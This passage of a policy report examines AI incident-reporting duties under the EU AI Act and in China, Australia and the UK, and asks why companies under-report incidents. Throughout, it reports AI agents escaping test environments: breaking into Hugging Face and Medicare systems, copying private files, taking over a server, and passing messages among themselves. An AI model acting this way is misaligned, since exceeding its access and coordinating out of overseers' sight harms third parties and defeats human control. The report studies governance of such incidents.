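### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Other lawyers doubt that the Act applied at all. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports lawyers' view that the research exemption places testing outside the Act. Euronews (2026), in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, asks whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

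| Point in dispute | For a duty to report | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Was there one of the four harms? | Agents ran code on 41 production machines and copied private files, which may be serious harm to property. If they read Europeans' personal data, they may also have breached fundamental rights law | Nobody was hurt, the site recovered, and the customer data involved were limited |
| Does the code's category of cyberattacks count? | OpenAI signed the code, and this was plainly a cyberattack | The code is voluntary and cannot widen the Act's definition |
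| Was the test exempt as research? | One of the two models was OpenAI's flagship, and the attack took place on another company's live servers | The other model was still in development, and the test was internal |
| Does OpenAI's own report settle it? | OpenAI treated the event as one to report | A cautious company may report an event without owing a report |

The research exemption looks like the weaker of the two main objections. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two models included Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If European customers could already use Sol in July, it is hard to argue that it had not yet reached the market. OpenAI might reply that Article 2(8) exempts the testing of any model, but the article refers to testing *before* a model goes on the market.

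It is harder to tell whether the harm is large enough, because the Act does not say how much property damage is serious, or whether the cost of investigating a break-in and rebuilding servers counts as damage. A company that has to replace machines and credentials after intruders have run code on its production systems has suffered a real loss, so the case for reporting seems stronger than the case against.

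That conclusion depends on facts that could easily have been different. If the agents had run only on an experimental model, the research exemption would be much stronger. If they had read a few files and left, there would be little harm to property. An incident with both features could reveal just as much about a model's ability to escape, yet its developer would have a good argument for not reporting it.

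OpenAI's report also came under a rule that the Commission could not yet enforce. The duty to report had applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026, almost two weeks after OpenAI announced its part in the attack. The code's five-day deadline would have fallen around 25 July, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings. Without a date for OpenAI's report, outsiders cannot tell whether it met that deadline.

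### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI's handling of its other incidents suggests that it reads the duty narrowly, as Euractiv inferred in September after the company filed no formal report about RubyGems, the software library. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw there. OpenAI said the agents had carried out harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' allegation.

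Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. The Brussels Times wrote that the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report, but Euractiv wrote 11 days later that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The Commission's spokesperson may have been referring to the Hugging Face report, or OpenAI may have passed on information about the wiki without filing it as a serious incident.

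OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not filing a serious incident report. The agents' posts were a nuisance to the site's moderator but hardly serious harm to property. Hennis (2026) concluded that the wiki incident fell below the Act's threshold in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*. A day later, Hennis argued in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the company had already told the Commission more than the law may have required.

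The Medicare break-in comes closer to being a serious incident, because it resembles the code's category of cyberattacks. Article 3(49) does not say that the harm has to occur in Europe. If OpenAI had applied the code's five-day limit from 12 August, when its security team had documented the break-in, it would have told the AI Office by 17 August, more than three weeks before it emailed Services Australia. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in. OpenAI would have had good arguments that it did not have to, since it had no evidence that the agent had seen personal information and the agent may have been in training.

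### When hundreds of agents act together

The definition is written for a single AI system that malfunctions and causes a single harm. Hundreds of agents carried out the Hugging Face attack, and some may have done nothing more harmful than leave a note that another agent later used.

It is not clear what "the AI system" was. If each agent is a system, most of them caused no serious harm, and only a generous reading of "indirectly" would connect an agent's note to a break-in by others. If the whole group is one system, the harm is easier to attribute, but the reporting company has to decide where the group begins and ends. The agents on the German wiki were also swapping tips, but OpenAI describes that episode as unrelated. The code lets a provider report several similar incidents together if it meets the deadline for the earliest, which reduces paperwork but gives no rule for deciding which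 events belong together.

A sensible regulator could solve this problem for a single developer by treating all the agents in a test as one system. That would not work for agents from different companies. Suppose one developer's agent posts a stolen password on a public site and another developer's agent uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The second developer can see the harm but may not know where the password came from. The first sees only that its agent posted some text. Each might report only part of the incident, and the first would probably report nothing.

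Communication between agents can also be a warning sign well before it causes harm. OpenAI's staff noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. No single agent had malfunctioned in a way that led to any of the four harms, so OpenAI had no clear reason under Article 55 to tell anyone.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models (Article 91), run its own evaluations (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93) (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs'*). It can also fine providers. Days before these powers began, Stan reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people.

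Martino Lena argues that access to documents may not be enough, because companies still partly decide what counts as safe and when they have tested a model enough. The law does not require them to explain those choices. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU rules also do not require an independent investigation after an incident.

The Commission first used its new powers to request information from AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the AI Office sent both companies formal requests after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside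 evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Commission had evidently not learned the number of incidents from incident reports, since it had to ask. This is good evidence that the reporting duty leaves gaps, though it does not show whether the companies broke the law or the law did not cover the incidents.

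In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three research and advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU needs staff and tools to check those declarations.

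On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. They could open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had announced no formal investigation.

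Bloomberg's sources described a possible charge of failing to assess risks during internal research, not of failing to report an incident. Article 55's reference to risks from a model's development would support that charge, and the companies could answer it with Article 2(8), which exempts research. If the Commission brings this charge, the case could settle whether the Act covers escapes from internal tests but leave open how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it.

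## Reporting duties in China, Australia, the United Kingdom and other countries

Nearly all leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so most governments have none on their territory. They could still require reports from companies that sell or use AI models in their country, but few do. In an August 2026 comparison of twenty jurisdictions, half imposed no duty of their own to report serious incidents involving general-purpose AI.

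### What the twenty-jurisdiction count shows

Schwab and colleagues collected laws, guidance, strategies and bills from nineteen national jurisdictions and the EU in June and July 2026. They kept the 101 documents that either defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or contained rules aimed at the particular risks of such models. They extracted the provisions mostly with the help of an AI model, whose work a researcher checked against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

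They found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some kind of incident-reporting duty. They also recorded 78 "confirmed absences", where a completed search turned up nothing. Ten jurisdictions had no duty of their own: Canada, Chile, France, Germany, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. In France and Germany, EU law applies instead.

Of the 27 provisions, 19 state no consequence for failing to report, and only three give both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those three are in EU law, and the third is a Brazilian resolution that requires reports within 72 hours when generative AI used in the courts goes wrong. Nine provisions are addressed to companies that provide AI models or systems, but only three of these are binding and in force, all in EU law.

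The figures of 27 and 78 do not give the share of jurisdictions with a reporting duty, since there were only twenty jurisdictions. The 78 absences may be documents that lack a reporting rule, but Schwab and colleagues do not explain the unit. The finding that ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no duty is easier to interpret.

Even that finding concerns only rules written with general-purpose AI in mind. The mapping leaves out ordinary privacy and cybersecurity laws, which may still cover an incident that involves AI. Switzerland, for example, has required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks within 24 hours since April 2025. The mapping also leaves out duties to report near misses, and it does not show whether anyone files or reads reports. A rule's legal form can also be misleading. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance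 to mean "obey".

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led mainly by Chinese institutions, reached a similar result by another method. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Both studies suggest that few countries have reporting rules made for AI, but neither measures what share of actual incidents the law misses.

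### South Korea, Japan and India

Outside the EU, reporting duties mostly fall on organisations that a regulator already supervised for other reasons.

| Country | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Financial companies | An AI incident that could grow into a threat to the financial system | "Immediately" | None. The guidelines are voluntary |
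| Japan | Public bodies and their AI suppliers | Incidents in the government's own use of generative AI | No fixed period | None stated |
| India, cyber incidents | Organisations that report to CERT-In, the national cyber emergency team | Cyber incidents, including attacks that use AI | 6 hours | None stated in the guidance |
| India, online platforms | Platforms that carry users' content | Material involving an offence that another law already makes reportable | None | Loss of legal protection for users' content |

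South Korea's AI Framework Act binds the developers of very powerful models, but Schwab and colleagues found that neither the act nor its enforcement decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. Wei and Heim had counted South Korea among the few places with a reporting mandate for general-purpose AI. The disagreement may come from a provision that requires developers of the largest models to set up a system for managing safety incidents and submit the results to the science ministry. This is a form of reporting, but it does not require a notice for each incident. A draft rule that was out for consultation in the summer may close part of the gap.

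The Korean financial guidelines are unusual in covering incidents that "may occur", so a bank could report a warning sign without deciding whether it was serious enough to count. However, no country in the mapping imposes a binding duty to report near misses.

India's AI guidelines propose a national incident database in which a report carries no threat of a penalty, and a committee of its central bank recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage financial firms to disclose incidents promptly. Experience in aviation suggests that people report more freely to a body that cannot punish them, so the lack of a penalty may be a strength if the aim is to learn from incidents. Schwab and colleagues, however, treat a duty without a consequence as incomplete.

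Using an existing reporting channel for AI incidents is quick, but the rules on what must be reported usually stay the same. If a bank's AI model fails without causing a data breach, an outage or a suspicious payment, the bank may not have to report it. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority partly avoided this problem by telling financial firms to file a report when the use of deepfakes or generative AI makes them suspicious.

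### China

China's shortest reporting deadlines come from cybersecurity law. Rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, took effect on 1 November 2025. Companies that run networks generally have four hours to report a serious incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. An incident is serious enough if, for example, it leaks the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The company must file a full report within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

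These rules cover cybersecurity incidents that have no human attacker, such as those caused by a software defect, so an AI agent that wrecked a company's network could trigger a report. But the damage has to be large, and the duty to report falls on whoever runs the damaged network. A developer whose agent quietly entered someone else's server would probably not have to report it.

China's main reporting duty specific to AI comes from its 2023 measures on generative AI services. A provider that finds its service producing illegal content must stop the content, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities. The measures set no deadline in hours or days. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude research and development that does not serve the public.

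Neither set of rules clearly covers a model that deceives its developer or escapes from an internal test without damaging a network. If a Chinese developer had an incident like the June takeover of OpenAI's own software server, whether it had to report the incident would depend on how much damage the outage did. The rules are more likely to cover a chatbot that encouraged suicide, because the measures on generative AI concern the content a model generates for the public. Even then, the provider would have to find the conversation and judge its content illegal.

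### Australia

Australia had several incident-reporting laws when OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, but none clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone.

Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) explains that the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act places its duties on the owners and operators of essential services. They have 12 hours to report an incident with a significant impact and 72 hours to report a lesser one. A statistics portal probably does not count as critical infrastructure. If it did, the duty would have fallen on the organisation responsible for it, which did not know about the break-in.

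The reporting duties in the Australian Government's *Cyber Security Act 2024* (2024) concern ransomware, and nobody had demanded a ransom. Privacy law did not help either, because the duty to report a breach of personal data also falls on the organisation that held the data, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records. An organisation that suspects a breach has 30 days to assess it, and must notify the regulator and the people affected as soon as practicable once it has reasonable grounds to think the breach is notifiable, according to the law firm JWS (2024).

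Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* advises organisations to rely on contracts, security controls and response plans until the law fully addresses such risks. Contracts, however, do little to help a victim that has no dealings with the AI's developer.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that notifying was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The complaint that existing law imposed no duty on the developer is therefore well founded for this incident.

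Australia's government was also poorly prepared to receive a report. Its national AI plan left major AI incidents to existing crisis procedures (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Keep Australians safe*). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later reviewed the Medicare case. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate". It also found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious cyber activity but were not designed to recognise this kind of incident. Officials were unsure whether it was new, so they did not consider its wider implications early, and a legal deadline for OpenAI would not have fixed that.

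The review recommended that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. On 10 November Albanese went further and said that Australia would require such reporting for both misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. That could cover a model that deceived its developer without breaking into anything. A new regulator could penalise companies that do not notify the government "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), though the announcement did not specify a deadline in hours or days. The government is also considering making it a crime for developers to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. It plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027.

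If the bill exempts research as the EU does, it could exclude the Medicare break-in that prompted it. OpenAI wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the break-in happened "during internal training and evaluation". Albanese has said that the regulator would oversee security controls during development as well as deployment, which suggests that he does not want such a gap.

### The United Kingdom

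The United Kingdom has no general AI law. It relies on existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields, so a bank reports serious problems to its financial regulators and a maker of medical devices reports injuries to the medicines regulator. These arrangements cover some harm from AI, but no regulator is specifically responsible for the developers of general-purpose models.

In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned that the UK government was likely to learn of new kinds of AI harm from the news. In *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane expected sector regulators to receive some reports but miss the novel harms of the most capable models. Other concerns were misuse, harm from AI companions, and failures in the government's own systems, such as one that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits. The paper recommended that the government start by reporting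 incidents in its own use of AI, ask regulators where the worst gaps were, and perhaps build a pilot database.

The paper supports its case with more than 10,000 incidents that news outlets had recorded since 2014. This count shows that AI fails often, but it doesn't show how many of those failures a British regulator would have missed.

Two years later, the gap for developers remained. Schwab and colleagues found two British provisions on reporting serious incidents. One is in a non-binding AI Security Institute template that asks developers to have reporting procedures but does not specify what should trigger a report. The other concerns official reporting arrangements that are not yet operating. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed deadlines of 24 hours for a first notice and 72 hours for a full report. But it was aimed at essential services, data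 centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, so it would not cover a company merely for developing AI models.

Britain can also learn about incidents without relying on company reports, because the AI Security Institute tests advanced models itself. In July 2026 the institute disclosed nineteen cases, across ten test runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people. However, developers choose which models to submit, and the institute has no legal power to make them change a model. Even when British officials have tested a model, they have no right to be told about an escape at the company that built it.

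### The OECD's common reporting framework

The framework that Perset and colleagues set out for the OECD is meant to make reports from different countries comparable. It has 29 criteria for describing an incident, including what happened, what harm it did and which AI system was involved. Governments can adapt the framework to their own laws.

A shared format could help analysts find patterns that no single country would notice. If hiring tools built on the same model unfairly rejected women in Australia and Japan, an analyst with comparable reports from both countries could look for a common cause. But the framework is voluntary. It does not require companies to file reports or governments to pass them on, and it sets no deadline, so it would help most where countries already have reports to compare.

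### When an incident crosses borders

Suppose a developer in California runs an agent on its own servers, and the agent breaks into a server in Australia that belongs to a Japanese company. The agent copies some source code but no personal data, and hurts nobody.

| Place | Who might have to report | Likely result under current law |
|---|---|---|
| California | The developer | No report, unless the agent deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk |
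| European Union | The developer, if it sells the model there | Arguable under the AI Act. A developer that signed the code of practice might have to tell the AI Office within five days |
| Australia | The Japanese company, if the server is part of critical infrastructure | Probably no report, and none at all until the company notices |
| Japan | The Japanese company | No report under privacy law, because no personal data leaked |

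The EU might therefore be the only government to receive a report, although nothing had happened in Europe. The AI Act's reporting duty would not require the AI Office to tell Australia or Japan. If the developer did report to California, the state's law would allow officials to pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments.

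A fourth party may also be involved, such as the outside laboratory that, according to Fischer and Presta, was running the Gemini test. Such a laboratory may have the best records of what happened, but the Californian and EU duties fall on the developer. If the laboratory is in yet another country, investigators may need that country's help to get the records.

Schwab and colleagues found that every reporting duty in their sample requires a single organisation to report on what it controls. No body is responsible for combining reports from different developers and countries. As a partial remedy, they mention that a country could keep its own incident database and share it with the EU's AI Office, which can demand information from developers. This would give smaller countries some access to the EU's powers, but the AI Office would still decide which incidents to pursue.

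## How many incidents go unreported, and why companies stay silent

Nobody has counted how many AI incidents happen, so there is no way to show that most go unreported. The closest thing to a count is a handful of public databases, which mostly collect incidents that have already been in the news.

### What the public databases count

The AI Incident Database held 1,597 incidents on 27 July 2026, according to *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026). By late September, the newest entry on the database's welcome page was number 1697 (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*), though the numbering runs slightly ahead of the actual count.

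The number of recorded incidents depends heavily on who looks for them and where. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database as of May 2024. One of them, Daniel Atherton, now writes its regular summaries. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that fake election videos in Kosovo prompted a search through older local news there. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the database's staff chose to research. In an earlier roundup, Atherton wrote that the work covers only "a fraction of the unreported (or underreported) reality".

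The OECD runs a much larger database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which software compiles from news articles. In mid-September 2026 the OECD site showed about 17,048 incidents and hazards. One of the newest entries concerned a study in which AI agents in a simulation developed their own shorthand, which harmed nobody. The count also rises and falls with the amount of news coverage. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that it jumped by almost 50% between April and October 2025, yet the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

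Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined these two databases with the AIAAIC Repository and used AI models to screen out hazards and merge duplicates. That left 9,001 incidents since 2016. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the true amount of harm cannot be lower than the amount on record. The count is therefore a minimum, and it doesn't show how much higher the true figure is.

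The databases are more useful for the narrower question of whether the law requires anyone to report the incidents already known. Atherton sorted the 148 new entries by theme. The last column below is a rough judgement based on the laws described in earlier sections.

| Theme | Entries | Would anyone have a duty to report? |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | Rarely, though a bank might have to report the fraud |
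| Political influence and fake political media | 25 | Rarely |
| False citations and other errors in formal records | 19 | Rarely |
| Robots, self-driving vehicles and other physical systems | 18 | Often, for US crashes of automated vehicles |
| Sexual abuse with synthetic images | 12 | Sometimes, when a platform finds images of children |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | Sometimes, if personal data leaked |
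| Chatbots linked to self-harm or violence | 11 | Possibly, under the EU AI Act |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | Sometimes |
| Decisions by police and other public bodies | 8 | Rarely, until the EU's high-risk rules apply |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | Rarely, for the same reason |

The "rarely" rows add up to 84 entries, or 57%, and many incidents in the other rows would not be reportable either. So the complaint's first premise, that the law leaves most AI incidents outside any reporting duty, is probably true of the incidents in this database. The 57% is not a measured rate, since a different search might have found fewer Kosovan election videos and more robotaxi crashes. It is also less alarming because most of the uncovered incidents are scams, fake videos and botched citations, which a law aimed at dangerous AI models could reasonably leave to the police, election authorities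 and courts.

### AI incidents in company filings

Chincholikar and Chawla tested one channel of disclosure, companies' filings with the SEC. They took 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, and matched 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. They then searched the annual reports, quarterly reports and notices of important events that each company filed in the 12 months after an incident.

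| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit or investigation, without the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. It mentioned both the kind of technology and the kind of harm in just 84 of the 278 cases.

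Three of the four specific disclosures involved a large sum of money or a lawsuit. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its driverless taxi company, and Meta named a lawsuit in its filings. General Motors also made the fourth disclosure, in an annual report, without setting aside a specific sum for it. The filings identified none of the sample's 57 errors by generative AI or its 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content.

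The count looks reliable. Chincholikar and Chawla registered their plan before calculating the results, and when they read every relevant filing for 40 randomly chosen incidents, they found no disclosures that their searches had missed. A second coder disagreed about all three "related lawsuit" cases, and on review one of them counted as a specific disclosure, which would make the total five.

Every incident in the sample was already public, so the 98.7% figure measures how often filings leave out known incidents, and the study can't detect hidden ones. Companies may also have discussed an incident in a blog post or press release, which the researchers did not search. Most importantly, an incident can seriously harm someone without being material to investors in a company as large as Alphabet, and Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla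 say their results are not evidence of lawbreaking.

Allmendinger and colleagues found much the same in a larger sample. Of 1,901 incidents, the companies themselves reported 33, or 1.7%. Both studies drew on the AI Incident Database, so their results are only partly independent. The companies' filings to investors covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as malfunctions and false answers, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies seem to disclose the risks that could cost them money, which is what securities law requires.

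General risk warnings in SEC filings have become much more common. In 2022, 68% of incidents involved a type of risk that never appeared in the company's filings, compared with 26% in the first half of 2026. But three quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no company that files with the SEC. OpenAI, which is not in the sample, was linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

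### Estimating the incidents that nobody listed

A standard way to estimate how many cases are missing from a set of incomplete lists is a method ecologists developed to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one database contains 300 AI incidents, another contains 200, and 60 appear in both. The first database contains 60 of the second one's 200 incidents, or 30%. If the second database is a fair sample of all incidents, the first contains about 30% of all incidents too, so the total is about 300 ÷ 0.3, or 1,000. The two databases together contain 300 + 200 − 60 = 440 different incidents, so about 560 are in neither.

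*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies a more elaborate version of this method to migrant deaths, using several overlapping reporting systems. The model divides incidents into groups. For each group, it estimates how many incidents no system recorded and adds that estimate to the number that at least one system recorded.

The simple calculation assumes that being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other. News-based lists violate this assumption because famous cases end up on both. If 50 of the 60 shared incidents were so famous that neither database could have missed them, removing them leaves lists of 250 and 150 incidents, with only 10 in common. The same calculation then gives 250 × 150 ÷ 10 = 3,750 obscure incidents, or 3,800 in total with the famous ones added back. The same two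 lists are therefore consistent with either 1,000 or 3,800 incidents, depending on why they overlap.

The estimate can also be too high. This would happen if one database searched only English-language news and the other only Balkan news, because they would share few incidents. It would also happen if analysts failed to notice that two entries describe the same event.

For AI, the first error is probably larger. The databases rely on much the same news coverage, and they take incidents from each other. In May 2024, the AI Incident Database credited 25 of its 657 incidents to the AIAAIC Repository. An estimate based on these two databases would therefore tend to be too low.

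The method estimates how many incidents could have been on the lists but were missed, so even a refined version could not count those recorded only in a developer's private logs. According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Public accounts appear to cover far fewer. If the complaint is right, most of OpenAI's incidents of this kind stayed out of public view until the state's lawyers asked, and comparing news databases would not have revealed them.

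### Drug side effects

Medicine has collected reports of harm for much longer. In 1964, after the thalidomide disaster, Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme for reporting suspected side effects of drugs. Doctors know about the scheme and have little to fear from using it.

Even so, most side effects go unreported. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared official reports with side effects found by other means, such as close monitoring of patients. The median study found that 94% of side effects went unreported. For serious reactions, the median was 80% in some studies of family doctors.

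This makes it plausible that most AI incidents also go unreported, since AI has newer reporting systems and fewer people trained to use them. But the 94% figure should not be applied to AI. Many drug side effects are mild and expected, and a doctor may see no point in reporting another case of nausea. Drug regulators can also manage without a complete count, because a few dozen reports of the same rare reaction may be enough to reveal a problem.

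Researchers obtained the figure because they could go to hospitals, look at patients and check what the official system had missed. Outsiders can't do that with an AI developer's logs. The closest equivalent is OpenAI's own review of billions of old runs, in which it found the Medicare break-in, but OpenAI decided what to look for and what to publish.

### Incidents that nobody detects or can trace

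Some companies stay silent because they don't know that anything happened. OpenAI was unaware of the Medicare break-in for about eight weeks, so a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have produced a report in that time. Near misses are even easier to overlook. In one case from Atherton's spring roundup, an apparently AI-generated sepsis alert prompted staff to give a dialysis patient fluids that may have been inappropriate, and a clinician stepped in. The software's maker would have had no reason to think anything had gone wrong unless someone at the hospital told the company.

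In other cases people notice the harm but can't tell whose system caused it. Chincholikar and Chawla started with 1,389 incidents. Of these, 398 involved only individuals or generic actors, such as unidentified scammers, and another 400 named organisations that the researchers could not identify with enough confidence. Together these are 57% of the total. When a criminal clones someone's voice to defraud their mother, she may never learn which company's software the criminal used, and that company may never learn of the fraud. Requiring developers to report incidents would not reveal such cases unless someone first traced them to a developer.

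A company can also detect a problem and decide that it isn't serious enough to report. Another entry in the spring roundup concerns a February 2026 school shooting in British Columbia. OpenAI allegedly did not alert the Canadian police, even though ChatGPT had flagged violent chats before the shooting. If that is accurate, the company needed a rule about when to tell the police, because better detection would not have helped.

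### What silence costs, and what disclosure costs

When a company discloses an incident, it immediately faces questions from officials, victims may sue, and rivals may win over nervous customers. If it stays silent, it avoids these consequences unless the incident comes out. It then faces all of them, plus any fine for failing to report and the loss of trust that follows a cover-up. A company that cared only about money would compare the cost of disclosing with the cost of being found out, multiplied by the chance of that happening.

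Under California's SB 53, a large developer that fails to file a required report can be fined up to $1 million per violation. If disclosure would cost the company $5 million (an invented figure, and a modest one for a company of that size), staying silent and being found out would cost it up to $6 million, and it would also lose trust.

| Chance that the incident comes out | Expected cost of silence, ignoring lost trust | Lost trust at which disclosure becomes the cheaper choice |
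|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.6 million | $44 million |
| 50% | $3 million | $4 million |
| 90% | $5.4 million | None. Disclosure is already cheaper |

The fine has little effect here because, at a 10% chance of discovery, it adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of silence. Only the fear of losing trust could persuade the company to report the incident. Raising the chance of discovery has a much larger effect. California law did not require reports for most of the known agent break-ins of 2026, so companies would not have been fined for staying silent about them.

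Larger penalties would change the result. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with worldwide turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. A 10% chance of that fine is an expected loss of €30 million, well above the cost of disclosure in this example, though regulators seldom impose the maximum. Allmendinger and colleagues cite cases in which US securities law led to penalties far above SB 53's limit. Altaba, formerly Yahoo, agreed to pay $35 million in 2018 for failing to disclose a huge data breach. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $100 million for misleading investors about the misuse of its users' data.

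How much companies lose by disclosing incidents is harder to pin down, but people who work with incident data believe that lawsuits account for much of it. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database hoping that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but eight years later they largely have not. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames much of this on liability. To sue for damages, a person has to show that they suffered harm, and an incident report is a written description of harm. The other side in a lawsuit can demand a company's internal documents, so a frank account of what went wrong may become evidence against the people who wrote it. This gives the companies best placed to understand a failure a strong reason not to write it down.

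McGregor argues that this pressure is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction trial, with about two thousand similar lawsuits waiting on the outcome. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, has settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability suits.

Companies still collect information about failures, but McGregor notes that they tend to file it under other names, such as bug reports, user complaints or model flaws. The advice to companies is to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. This might well make a company's products safer, but it would also keep the reasons for the changes inside the company, where no other developer could learn from them.

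Caroline Jeanmaire of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, argues that reporting incidents can help a company in court. She told Bloomberg Government that companies have to show they acted reasonably, and that a company has documents to prove it if it reported incidents, learned from them and made improvements. This is a good argument for companies that acted on what they learned, but a weaker one for companies whose records show that staff overlooked warnings. For example, OpenAI's account of the weeks before the Hugging Face attack includes on-call staff advising that the test could keep running, which a plaintiff's lawyer could use against the company.

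Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, also expects reporting to invite litigation, and doubts that a broad requirement would produce much useful information. He would limit reporting to critical incidents involving specific capabilities. Legislators could instead create a safe harbour that limits how courts may use the reports, but every such protection weakens the legal position of people who were harmed.

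### Why some companies spoke anyway

If companies only weighed the harm to themselves in this way, OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face would be easy to explain. The victim had already gone public, police were involved, and investigators might soon have traced the agents to OpenAI. Discovery was close to certain, so announcing it first would do OpenAI less harm than waiting to be found out.

The Medicare email and Anthropic's announcements fit less well. Services Australia had not noticed its break-in, and two of the three organisations whose systems Claude models entered had not noticed theirs, so the companies may have thought discovery unlikely. None of the companies has given a full account of its motives, so any explanation involves some guesswork, but several are plausible.

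The chance of discovery was higher than it looked. After July, journalists, volunteers and members of Congress were asking about further incidents, and dozens of employees must have known about each one. A company that has just promised to be open also stands to lose more trust if it is caught hiding something. Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful about safety, so a cover-up would hurt it more than a company that makes no such claim.

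Another possible explanation is that people inside these companies thought reporting the incidents was the right thing to do. Security engineers have a strong custom of telling a system's owner about an unfixed flaw, because the owner needs to know. This would explain why OpenAI wrote to Services Australia at all, though not why it took a month to do so.

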